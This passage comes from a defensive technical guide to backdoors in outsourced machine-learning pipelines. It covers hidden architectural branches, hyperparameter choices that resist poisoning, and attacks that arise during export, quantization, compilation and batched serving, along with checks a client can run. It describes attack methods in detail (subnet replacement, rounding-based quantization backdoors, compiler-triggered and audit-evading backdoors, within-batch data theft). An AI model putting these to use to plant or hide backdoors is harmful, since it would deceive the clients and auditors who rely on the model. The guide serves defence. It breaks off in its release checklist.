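The third step is the most useful because an attacker who doesn't know the client's weights has few places to read a trigger from. Langford and colleagues advise checking wherever the attacker can still predict what the data means, including the raw input, the output and any layers the client will keep frozen. The GoogLeNet backdoor, for example, read only the model's output scores and activated when an image resembled three particular classes at once.

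The same check should work on Briglia and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Such a model represents text as a sequence of numbers, which an early layer converts into internal values. The model may also use the numbers to work out where an image belongs in the sequence. The attack's branch read the numbers again at layer 24, which is hard to justify.

For the fourth step, a blocklist of dangerous operations would not be enough, because Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate from just four operations. They suggest banning chains of operations that have no weights, apart from known exceptions such as Mish, a legitimate activation function. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest calculating the range of values that each component can produce. A component whose range does not depend on the weights may be a detector.

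### Removing a branch

Removing a branch also tests whether the model needs it. A backdoor branch does little or nothing on ordinary inputs, so the model should make almost the same predictions without it. If it does, the client can leave the branch out. If accuracy falls, the branch may have a legitimate purpose, or the other layers may have adapted to a leaky detector. The client can then retrain the network without the branch and compare the results.

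When a trusted definition of the network exists, rebuilding the model from it is safer than cutting out a hidden branch, because rebuilding also leaves out any branch that nobody noticed. The client loads the delivered weights into the trusted code and checks that the predictions match on ordinary data. This would also help against the vision-language attack, which saves its steering vector with the weights. The trusted code has no place for that extra entry and would normally report it. A backdoor in the weights themselves would remain.

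Langford and colleagues propose a wrapper called a weight sandbox for clients who can neither identify the branch nor rebuild the network. It puts a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer alters the input, so the trigger no longer reaches the detector in the expected form. In their tests, the wrapper disrupted the backdoors and slightly reduced accuracy. The branch is still in the model, though, and an attacker who obtained the wrapper's weights could probably work out a new trigger.

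### What graph inspection can miss

A separate path from input to output is fairly easy to see in a graph, but an interleaved backdoor may contain no single part that looks malicious. Harmless graphs can also look suspicious. Langford and colleagues say that part of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. Inspecting the graph also won't catch a branch added afterward.

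Briglia and colleagues tried to detect the attack while the model was running. Their monitor measures how much the model's internal values change from one layer to the next and flags an input when the pattern differs from that of ordinary inputs. On Qwen3-VL, it detected all 500 triggered questions and wrongly flagged 2.6% of ordinary ones. On BLIP, it detected 92.4% of triggered searches and wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary ones.

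At 10,000 ordinary questions a day, a 2.6% false-alarm rate means 260 false alarms. The monitor can also identify the word most responsible for an alarm, which would speed up review. On Qwen3-VL, it picked out the trigger in 499 of 500 cases. But the client needs access to the model's internal values, so the monitor would not work through an ordinary hosted endpoint. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread the steering over several layers to make it less visible.

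Nobody knows how well these checks work in general, because researchers have few architectural backdoors to test them on. Childress and colleagues note in their survey that *BackdoorBench* mostly covers poisoned data and altered weights, while structural attacks are limited to small collections made by individual research groups. TrojAI, a US government-sponsored series of detection challenges, turned to structural backdoors in 2024, but according to the survey, its best detectors have been shown to work mainly on poisoned data. The survey calls for tests with several branches that each look harmless alone. A provider's high score on a backdoor benchmark may therefore be no evidence about hidden branches.

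### When the architecture came from a search

A searched architecture has no published design to compare with, which weakens the second step. Unusual wiring is also normal in searched networks, which weakens the fourth. Langford and colleagues add that these networks often contain many unexplained numbers, because the search balances accuracy against speed and the limits of particular hardware. An attacker can also rewrite an ordinary network to look like the product of a search.

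The rule about the raw input still helps, because many search spaces do not allow a connection from the image to a late layer. In DARTS, for example, each cell receives its input from the two cells before it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to make DARTS find an architectural backdoor by rewarding networks that did worse when the trigger was present. The effect barely changed predictions and disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning. The only backdoors that survived needed impossible inputs, such as negative pixel values.

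Bober-Irizar and colleagues think the DARTS search space was too simple to contain a lasting checkerboard backdoor. EVAS later had more success with ordinary cells, but it did not add a hidden branch. A simple search space therefore seems to offer some protection against hidden branches, although one failed attempt is limited evidence. Bober-Irizar's team expects that freer searches, such as those that produce randomly wired networks, could hide more sophisticated backdoors.

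A client can recover much of the second step by asking for the search result in its shortest form. For a DARTS cell, this is a list of connections, each with one operation. The client can generate the full network from that list with trusted software and either train it directly or use it as the reference for the delivered graph. Any extra branch in the delivered graph would show up as a difference from the reference, but this check would still miss EVAS.

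The client should agree on this with the provider before the search starts. The contract can require a search space in which only the first layer reads the raw input, and can require the provider to deliver the short description. If the provider says its best network needs another connection to the input, the client can train the network with and without that connection and see whether the difference in accuracy justifies keeping it.

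## How hyperparameter tuning raises or lowers resistance to backdoors

The hyperparameters the pipeline chooses affect how easily a model learns a backdoor from poisoned data. With some settings, a handful of poisoned images is enough, while others require several times as many.

An honest tuner working on data that someone else has poisoned may look only at accuracy and pick settings that make the backdoor easy to learn. A dishonest tuner may pick such settings deliberately, but most of the evidence concerns honest tuners.

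### Why settings affect a rare trigger

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 50 of 50,000 training images. Each epoch, or pass through the data, includes those 50 images once, so the model trains on poisoned images 500 times in 10 epochs and 5,000 times in 100. Longer training therefore gives the model more chances to learn the trigger.

Batch size determines how much each poisoned example affects an update. One poisoned image contributes about 1% of the update in a batch of 100, but all of it in a batch of one. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested the effect of batch size on models that describe program code in words. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. Dilution by clean examples may not fully explain the drop, because larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch.

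Regularization can discourage a model from learning a rare pattern such as a backdoor trigger. If each of the 50 poisoned images has a loss of 5 until the model learns the trigger, learning it can lower the average loss over all 50,000 images by at most 0.005. When the weights that detect the trigger add more than 0.005 to the regularization penalty, the sum of loss and penalty is lower without them. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that regularization typically reduced the attack success rate, but some forms had no effect or raised it slightly.

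The learning rate can have a similar effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat it as a basic form of regularization, since a well-chosen rate makes a model less likely to overfit small groups of examples. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) finds that the success of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger, and the model's complexity, which the tuner controls through hyperparameters.

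### Poisoned data change the best settings

Researchers who test a model against poisoning often keep the hyperparameters fixed as they add more poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that such tests are too pessimistic, because tuning in practice would respond to the damage with different settings.

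They studied attacks that raise a model's overall error, not backdoors. The setting they tuned was $\lambda$, the strength of L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of $\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ for large weights. Their formulation sets the attacker against the tuner:

$$\min_{\Lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, w^*\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; L\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \Lambda,\, w\big)$$

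The right-hand part is ordinary training, which fits the weights $w$ to the clean training data $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poisoned examples $D_p$, using the hyperparameters $\Lambda$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximize the loss on the validation data, while the tuner chooses $\Lambda$ to minimize it. Earlier work left out the tuner's choice. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, so the researchers approximate a solution by repeatedly training the model, adjusting the poisoned examples to raise the validation loss, and adjusting $\lambda$ to lower it.

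*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests from logistic regression to small neural networks and to a second kind of regularization, L1. Each model learned to distinguish two classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, from 5,000 training images. The attacker could replace up to 35% of these images and knew everything about the model and the tuner's validation data.

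The error rose sharply with the amount of poison when the researchers used no regularization or a $\lambda$ tuned on clean data. A very high $\lambda$ kept the error steady under attack but made the model worse when there was no attack. When the tuner could adjust $\lambda$ to the poisoned data, the error rose only moderately, and without an attack the model did about as well as an unregularized one. The chosen $\lambda$ increased with the amount of poison, then levelled off. Regularization helped neural networks more than logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more to exploit.

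The defence needs a small set of trusted validation data, 500 or 1,000 images in these experiments. Ordinary cross-validation does not provide this, because it takes its validation sets from the poisoned training data. A client who has a few hundred examples from a reliable source should reserve them for tuning if the service allows it. More trusted data did not always help, partly because the simulated attacker had access to it too.

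These experiments are also evidence against reusing old settings. If someone has poisoned the newer data, a client who reuses an earlier tuning result, as Google's tabular workflow allows, is in much the same position as the tuner with a fixed $\lambda$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues recommend that organizations training on untrusted data adjust their hyperparameters regularly.

However, retuning alone would probably not stop a backdoor. In these experiments, the tuner strengthened regularization because the attack raised the error on trusted data. A backdoor barely changes that error, so a tuner who measures only clean accuracy has no reason to strengthen regularization.

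### Measuring resistance with an artificial trigger

Mithridates, a method by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, plants its own harmless backdoor and measures how easily the model learns it. This gives the tuner the missing signal about backdoor resistance.

The artificial trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input, paired with one label. The tester doesn't know what trigger a real attacker would use, so this one is meant to be easier to learn than any realistic trigger. An attacker could use a larger pattern but would gain little, because patches covering 2–10% of an image can fool even unpoisoned models.

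The method has four steps.

1. Run an ordinary hyperparameter search for accuracy.
2. Train new models with those settings while increasing the share of data that carries the artificial trigger, from 0.001% to 1%. The share at which the trigger's success is halfway between its lowest and highest values is the resistance point.
3. Poison the data at twice that share and search again, this time for settings that keep accuracy high and the trigger's success low.
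4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

Some search tools can pursue only one goal. For these, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the two into a single score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,A_{\text{clean}} - (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta_{\text{trigger}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \Delta_{\text{trigger}}}$$

$A_{\text{clean}}$ is clean accuracy, and $A_{\text{trigger}}$ is the success rate of the artificial trigger. The tuner sets $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$, the loss of clean accuracy they would accept, and $\Delta_{\text{trigger}}$, the reduction in the trigger's success rate they want in return. Accepting a 3-point loss for a 100-point reduction gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.97.

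Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on four image datasets and one text dataset. The table converts their resistance points into numbers of training examples.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → resistant settings | Resistance point | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (is the person smiling?) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 |
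| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 |

Resistance rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. On CIFAR-10, a model with settings chosen only for accuracy started learning the artificial trigger after three poisoned images, and a model with the resistant settings still needed only 16.

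As intended, real backdoors needed more poisoned images under the resistant settings. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger needed 97 poisoned images with the ordinary settings and 294 with the resistant ones. For a "clean-label" attack, in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels, the number rose from 9 to 33. Across four realistic attacks, resistance improved by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7.

A simple rule such as "use more regularization" would not replace the search. On CIFAR-10, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) had by far the most influence on accuracy, with an importance score of 0.36, but its score for the trigger was only 0.05. Momentum, which carries part of one update into the next, scored 0.01 for accuracy and 0.07 for the trigger. A tuner could therefore change some settings that affect the backdoor with little effect on accuracy.

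### What the extra resistance costs

Large gains in resistance make the model much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, raising resistance about ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, which would make the model useless for most purposes. Tuning can make a small attack fail, but it cannot protect a client whose data come largely from people they do not trust.

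Average accuracy can also hide a larger drop on some classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10's training data, leaving 500, and found that the resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. This is plausible because settings that stop a model from learning a rare trigger may also stop it from learning rare but genuine cases. In a fraud or medical model, the rare cases may be the ones that matter most.

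The whole procedure takes a moderate amount of computing for a small model. It required training about 500 models for each dataset, compared with 99 for the ordinary search alone. At eight to ten minutes per model, the CIFAR-10 experiment would take a single GPU about 75 hours. Later runs can reuse the resistance point and skip the first search.

Mithridates can also tune the architecture. In an AutoML example on FashionMNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the search vary the activation function, the dropout and the design of the layers in a four-layer network. Resistance rose from 0.028% to 0.192%, or from about 17 poisoned images to 115, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Tuning the hyperparameters alone had raised resistance less and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. This search measured resistance to a trigger, whereas most robustness-aware architecture searches measure resistance to evasion.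 But it was a toy example on an easy dataset, so the gain may not carry over to a commercial search.

The resistance point is only an estimate. A well-designed trigger might need fewer examples than the artificial one, although a few-shot attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discuss needed a much larger share of its data. Expressing the result as a share can also mislead. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studied models trained to match related inputs such as images and captions, found that attack success stayed almost constant as the dataset shrank, so the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share. If that holds for a client's model, collecting ten times as much clean data would not force an attacker to poison ten times as many examples.

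### When attackers choose their own settings

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, object that Mithridates assumes an attacker who trains with the same settings as everyone else. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own devices, and a server averages the results. A malicious participant can see the settings that the server gives to honest participants and choose different ones for their own training in response.

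Lachnit and Karame tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious. Raising the honest participants' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest attack success rate that the attackers could reach by 4 to 52 percentage points, depending on the attack. Raising the honest participants' number of epochs per round from 2 to 20 lowered it by 13 to 62 points. Increasing their weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made little difference during the attack but helped the backdoor fade afterwards.

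The researchers then fixed one recommended set of honest settings and let attackers tune their own. A simpler attacker tuned each setting separately, and a stronger one searched over all of them together. The ASR of an attack called Chameleon fell from 72.3% to between 10.4% and 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while clean accuracy fell by about 4 points. A3FL, which optimizes its trigger during training, was much harder to stop. Even with an added server defence, its ASR fell only from 95.0% to 52.5% for the simpler attacker and 72.8% for the stronger one.

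The objection is right for federated learning, but it is weaker for an ordinary AutoML job, where the provider trains one model with one set of hyperparameters and data contributors cannot choose their own learning rate. A contributor can still change the trigger or add more examples, but Mithridates allows for both by using an easy trigger and counting the examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested federated learning and raised the share of participants an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 from 4% to 9%, but they assumed that malicious participants controlled only their data.

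Recommended settings also do not transfer between federated and central training. Lachnit and Karame found that smaller batches for honest participants in federated learning weakened the backdoor, whereas *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* found that smaller batches in central training strengthened it. In federated learning, smaller batches give the honest participants more updates to counteract the attacker. In central training, the same batch size applies to clean and poisoned examples, so smaller batches also give the poisoned examples more influence. A client should measure resistance on their own pipeline instead of copying a published value.

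### If the tuner is dishonest

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, and Lachnit and Karame all assume that whoever chooses the model's hyperparameters is honest. None of them demonstrates a complete attack in which a dishonest tuner chooses hyperparameters to make a backdoor easier to plant.

The closest evidence comes from Lachnit and Karame's rerun of other researchers' A3FL experiments. They noticed that in the original setup, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant rate, the backdoor was about 42% less successful after the attack and faded up to 79% sooner, but clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. Nothing suggests that the original researchers meant to deceive anyone, but a dishonest tuner could time such a drop on purpose.

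The tuner would also need poisoned examples in the training data, perhaps from an accomplice who contributes to the dataset. A provider that trains the model has easier options, such as poisoning the data or manipulating the training run. The threat is therefore most relevant to a client who receives the architecture and hyperparameters and trains the model in-house, as the bank considered doing.

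The experiments did not look for the weakest settings, so it is unclear how much the tuner would gain. After ordinary tuning for accuracy, the CIFAR-10 model could already learn the artificial trigger from three images, so there was little room to make it less resistant. There is more room with the single-pixel trigger, which needed 97 images.

The client can limit this risk by measuring the resistance point twice, once with the delivered settings and once with the defaults of a standard training library. If the delivered settings are much less resistant and no more accurate, the client should use the defaults. An honest search for accuracy can also produce low resistance, so low resistance would not prove dishonesty.

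### A choice between two settings

Consider an invented client with 50,000 training items. The provider's search has found two good settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Errors on 10,000 clean items | 600 | 680 |
| Poisoned items needed to learn the trigger | 50 | 500 |
| Share of the training data | 0.1% | 1% |

A tuner that compares only accuracy selects A. The report to the client would show that A was 0.8 points more accurate, but not that an attacker now needs only a tenth as many poisoned items.

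Whether B is worth the 80 extra errors depends on how many items an attacker could plausibly add. If the answer is 20, A is good enough. If it is 1,000, neither setting is, and the client needs to control its data sources more tightly. B is useful in between. Suppose the client's estimate is 200, and a test with 200 poisoned items shows that the artificial trigger works on 98% of inputs under A and 3% under B. With an $\alpha$ of 0.97, the combined scores are

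$$\text{A: } 0.97 \times 94.0 - 0.03 \times 98 \approx 88.2 \qquad \text{B: } 0.97 \times 93.2 - 0.03 \times 3 \approx 90.3$$

A tuner that used this score would select B. Before accepting B, the client should check which classes the extra errors fall in. If all 80 were in a class with 500 test items, accuracy on that class would drop by 16 points. The client could also keep A and limit how much an attacker can add, for example by capping each contributor at 40 items, although this fails if several contributors work together.

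To make this choice, the client should ask the provider for:

- the accuracy of several leading candidates, overall and for each class, and not just the winner's;
- each candidate's resistance point, as a number of items as well as a share, with the size of the test trigger;
- the full list of chosen settings and the ranges searched;
- the source of the validation data, and whether the provider tuned on the current dataset or reused an earlier result.

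If the provider does not measure resistance, the client may be able to measure it through the ordinary upload page, because the test changes only the training data. The client stamps a trigger on 200 items in a copy of the dataset, gives them all the same wrong label, submits the copy as a separate job and tries the trigger on the finished model. Repeating this with 50 and 500 items would give a rough resistance point for the price of three jobs. The service may retune for each upload, so the client should fix the settings wherever the service permits, as Autopilot does through its editable plan. The client should delete the test models afterwards, since some of them will contain a working backdoor. This test measures how well the pipeline resists poison from data contributors, but a dishonest provider could still add a backdoor to the model it delivers.

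## Export, serving and automatic retraining

Clients usually test a model as it comes out of training, but the version their users rely on is different. Before deployment, software saves the model in a new file format, often lowers the precision of its numbers, and compiles it for a particular chip. A server then processes requests from many users together, and a scheduled job may replace the model every month. A backdoor can enter or become active at any of these steps, after the model has passed its tests.

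### The exported file

Export copies a model from its training framework into a format other software can read, such as ONNX. The export tool writes a new computation graph, and a compromised tool can add a hidden branch to it. Childress and colleagues cite forensic scans showing that harmless architectures gained dormant branches only when a tampered tool exported them. An accuracy test in the training framework cannot reveal such a branch because it never runs the exported graph.

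An attacker can also alter the file later, while it is stored on a server or a phone. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) showed that overwriting a very small part of a stored network can give it a backdoor. For this subnet replacement attack, the attacker needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights.

The attacker first trains a separate, very narrow network $b$ to recognize the trigger. It is usually just one channel wide, while an ordinary layer may have hundreds of channels. Training minimizes

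$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b(x)^2 + \lambda\,(b(x') - a)^2\,\big]$$

This makes the output of $b$ close to 0 on an ordinary image $x$ and close to a large number $a$, such as 20, on a triggered image $x'$. The attacker overwrites an equally narrow strip of the victim's network with $b$, cuts its links to the neighbouring channels, and connects its output to the target class. The strip then adds almost nothing to the target's score on ordinary images but adds about $a$ on a triggered image, which is normally enough to outweigh the other classes.

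In VGG-16, the strip made up less than 0.05% of the network. Qi and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and attacked every copy. The table gives the median results.

| Architecture | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 points |
| ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 points |

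Narrow networks lose the most accuracy because their output depends more on each channel. A quick accuracy test on the phone would reveal the 9-point loss on MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, but would probably miss the loss on VGG-16, which amounts to 24 extra errors in 10,000 images.

A client can detect the overwritten file by comparing it with a known good copy, although Qi and colleagues say that practitioners seldom consider even this simple check. They also demonstrated a version of the attack, on Windows and Linux, that changes the model as it loads. The stored file stays the same, so checking it does not detect the change.

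### Conversion to lower precision

Training usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantization converts the weights to 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which take less memory and allow faster calculation. The software divides each weight $w$ by a step size $s$, rounds the result and multiplies it by $s$ again:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

Rounding weights to the nearest 0.1 changes 0.34 to 0.3 and 0.36 to 0.4. These shifts usually reduce accuracy only slightly, but a large model has millions of them, and an attacker can use their combined effect.

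A dishonest trainer can prepare a backdoor that stays inactive at full precision and activates when the client quantizes the model with honest software. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) calls this a quantization-conditioned backdoor. During training, the attacker penalizes the model for responding to the trigger at full precision and for failing to respond at low precision. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a replication of an earlier attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. At full precision, the model had the same clean accuracy as one with an ordinary backdoor, about 83%. The trigger worked only at reduced precision, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% at 8 bits.

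A dishonest conversion tool can instead add a backdoor to a model that had none. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack that works entirely by choosing whether to round values up or down. It needs no training data, only the small unlabelled sample that clients upload to calibrate the conversion (512 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

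QURA first computes a trigger that pushes the original model towards the target class. For each weight, it then determines which rounding direction would strengthen the trigger and which would preserve clean accuracy. If the two agree, it fixes the weight in that direction. If they conflict, it usually rounds to preserve accuracy, but it rounds a small share of these weights to strengthen the trigger, choosing those that help the trigger most for the least damage to accuracy. This share was 3% of the conflicting weights in the 4-bit image tests. The effect builds up from layer to layer.

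| Model and dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy, honest → attacked conversion | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 4 bits | 64.1% → 63.2% | 100% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 8 bits | 65.4% → 65.0% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 91.6% → 91.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 92.1% → 88.9% | 35.1% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 4 bits | 79.4% → 83.8% | 99.98% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 8 bits | 84.3% → 83.8% | 99.94% |

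At 8 bits the steps are smaller, so each rounding choice moves a weight less and the attack is often weaker. But using 8 bits gave the vision transformer almost no protection. At 4 bits, the attacked transformer was over 4 points more accurate than the honestly converted one, so a client who compared the two conversion services by accuracy would have chosen the backdoored model. The attacked model was probably more accurate because QURA optimizes its rounding for accuracy as well as for the backdoor.

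Testing the original model is useless against QURA because the original has no backdoor. The converted model is hard to test because many detection methods need gradients, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that current tools do not directly compute them for quantized models. According to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the overwhelming majority of tests of backdoor defences use full-precision models, even though 8-bit and 4-bit models are standard in industry.

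Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the weights before and after conversion. If the provider has agreed to round every weight to the nearest step, no weight should move by more than half a step unless it was outside the format's range. With a step of 0.1, moving a weight from 0.34 to 0.4 would break the rule, because the shift is 0.06 and the limit is 0.05. Some legitimate tools round certain weights away from the nearest step to improve accuracy, so the client needs to agree on the method in advance. A client who has the original model can avoid the problem by converting it with trusted software.

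### Compilation

A compiler turns the computation graph into a program for a particular chip. To make the program faster, it merges and reorders operations. This can slightly change the result, because computers round at each step. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured these differences in three widely used compilers. The outputs of the original and compiled models differed by less than a millionth, and both models predicted the same class for every image sampled.

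Researchers have built models in which a small numerical difference between the original and compiled versions activates a backdoor, without altering the compiler. The attacker designs a trigger that brings certain internal values very close to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, and a triggered image produces 4.999999 in the original model and 5.000001 in the compiled one. The original blocks the value and the compiled model lets it through. The attacker trains the later layers to choose the target class when the value gets through.

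The researchers tested six image models with the three compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, it worked on 96.6% to 100% of images. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models made the same prediction at least 99.9% of the time. Comparing their predictions on a test set would therefore miss this backdoor, although it is a good way to find compiler bugs.

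The attacker can also target the backdoor at one combination of compiler and hardware. In one experiment, the trigger worked on 99.8% of images when PyTorch's compiler prepared the model for a GPU. With the same compiler on a CPU, or with either of the other compilers, the rate was 10.8%, close to chance. A client who tests the compiled model on an office computer could therefore miss a backdoor that is active on the production server.

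Fine-tuning before compilation weakened the backdoor but did not fully remove it. On two CIFAR-10 models, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 24% and 18%, compared with about 10% for a clean model.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also looked for accidental triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found them in 31. They searched for images on which a model's two leading classes were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could change the winner, and then removed the parts of each image that mattered least. The triggers left were fairly large, and no attacker had chosen the resulting class. The finding is evidence that compiled models can disagree with their originals, but weaker evidence that these 31 models are dangerous.

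A malicious compiler can add a backdoor without relying on rounding. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a compiler that inserts a trigger detector into the models it compiles, with a 100% attack success rate and no loss of accuracy. In a compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line section of machine code. According to the paper, finding such a backdoor in the compiled model is intractable in general unless the searcher already knows the precise attack. The client's best protection is to compile the model with a trusted copy of the compiler. Childress and colleagues warn that a malicious chip could interfere at an even lower level, where software checks cannot detect it.

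Language models can also behave differently in an audit than in deployment. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when the prompt contains a trigger word and a particular speed optimization is on. An auditor who runs the model in the slower mode, which executes operations one at a time, sees a harmless answer even if the prompt contains the trigger word. When the client turns the optimization on, the same prompt produces the attacker's answer. The audit should therefore use the production settings.

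### Requests that share a batch

Servers often batch requests from several users to make better use of the hardware. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's request. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues showed that a few extra operations in the architecture can break this separation (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*).

When the attacker's request contains the trigger, the hidden operations copy data between positions in the batch. The attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it with one of their own. The copying is deterministic, so these attacks work whenever the trigger activates them.

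The attacker can also steer another user's answer by changing the model's calculations at one layer. In tests on three language models, steering made the model repeat the user's question in 88% to 100% of cases at the best layer, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack. An attacker who can read the answer then learns the question. Attackers do not control who shares their batch, so they would struggle to target a particular person, but they could still collect data from whoever is in it.

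A client who tests the model with one request at a time cannot find this backdoor, because there is no other request to read or change. Even a test with full batches would need to include the trigger.

Küchler and colleagues therefore developed a program that examines the graph instead of testing inputs. It gives each user in the batch a number and tracks which users could have influenced every value in the model. For efficiency, it records only the lowest and highest user numbers. When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as follows:

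$$(a_{\min}, a_{\max}) \star (b_{\min}, b_{\max}) = \big(\min(a_{\min}, b_{\min}),\; \max(a_{\max}, b_{\max})\big)$$

A value that depends only on user 2 has the label (2, 2). Combining that value with another from user 2 leaves the label unchanged. Combining it with a value from user 4 gives the label (2, 4), and no later combination can make the two numbers equal again. The model's weights have a neutral label that doesn't change other labels.

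If all of user 2's outputs have the label (2, 2), no other request in the batch can have affected them, a property called non-interference. The check proves this for every possible input, including triggers that nobody has thought of. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to analyse.

The proof applies only to the input size that the program examined, so an attacker could hide a branch that works at another size. It also assumes that the compiler and server work correctly, and it does not cover timing leaks. A model that passes can still contain an ordinary backdoor that changes the attacker's own result.

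Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 public model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe at the tested size and found leakage in 269. It could not determine whether the rest were safe, partly because it needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the file.

The leaks were unintended and came from dynamic quantization, which chooses the step size while the model runs. The operation responsible finds the smallest and largest values in the whole batch and divides that range into 255 steps. If one user's values run from −1 to 1 and are processed alone, the step is about 0.008 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.502. If another user's request in the same batch contains a value of 9, the range widens from 2 to 10 and the step grows to about 0.039, so the first user's 0.5 becomes 0.510.

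Küchler and colleagues say this leakage may be difficult to exploit. Even so, one customer's request can slightly change another's result. A provider could avoid this by calculating a separate range for each request.

### Access to the serving platform

Many of these attacks require access to the provider's systems or software. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite two cases that make such access plausible. A 2019 lawsuit alleged that Tencent Cloud had deliberately degraded a startup's model, and in 2024 an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. Neither allegation involved a backdoor in a model.

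An outsider may get into the server through a software flaw. Qi and colleagues cite a known memory flaw in an outdated version of NVJPEG, an Nvidia library that decodes images. An attacker could use it to run code on a server still running that version, and then change the model as it loads. The provider has to keep the software up to date for a hosted endpoint, and the client has to do so for an exported model.

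### Scheduled retraining

Retraining replaces the model that the client tested. If the job runs automatically, poisoned examples can pass from a contributor into a deployed model without anyone deciding to accept them. The client approved the pipeline once, before anyone had seen the data that each run uses.

Repeated retraining also lets an attacker work slowly. Take the CIFAR-10 model that needed 97 poisoned images to learn a single-pixel trigger, and suppose the attacker can add ten such images a month without attracting attention. If the service retrains every month on all the data it has collected, the attacker passes 97 in the tenth month. They can also try the trigger on each new model and keep adding images until it works. A monthly limit of ten items per contributor would not prevent this, but training on only the last six months of data would hold the attacker to 60 images.

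Many pipelines may automatically deploy a new model if it is at least as accurate as the old one. This rule stops a broken model but not a backdoored one. It can even slightly favour a backdoored model if the test set comes from newly collected data. Some poisoned examples will end up there with their false labels, and a model that has learned the trigger will be scored as correct for predicting those labels.

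Even retraining from scratch on clean data would not remove a backdoor introduced by a compromised conversion tool or compiler, because the tool can add it again to every new version.

### Checks before each release

The client should treat any change to the file, precision, compiler, hardware or training data as a new release, and repeat the relevant checks.

1. **Keep the approved original.** The client stores the full-precision model and its graph where the provider cannot alter them. Without this copy, there is nothing reliable to compare later versions with.

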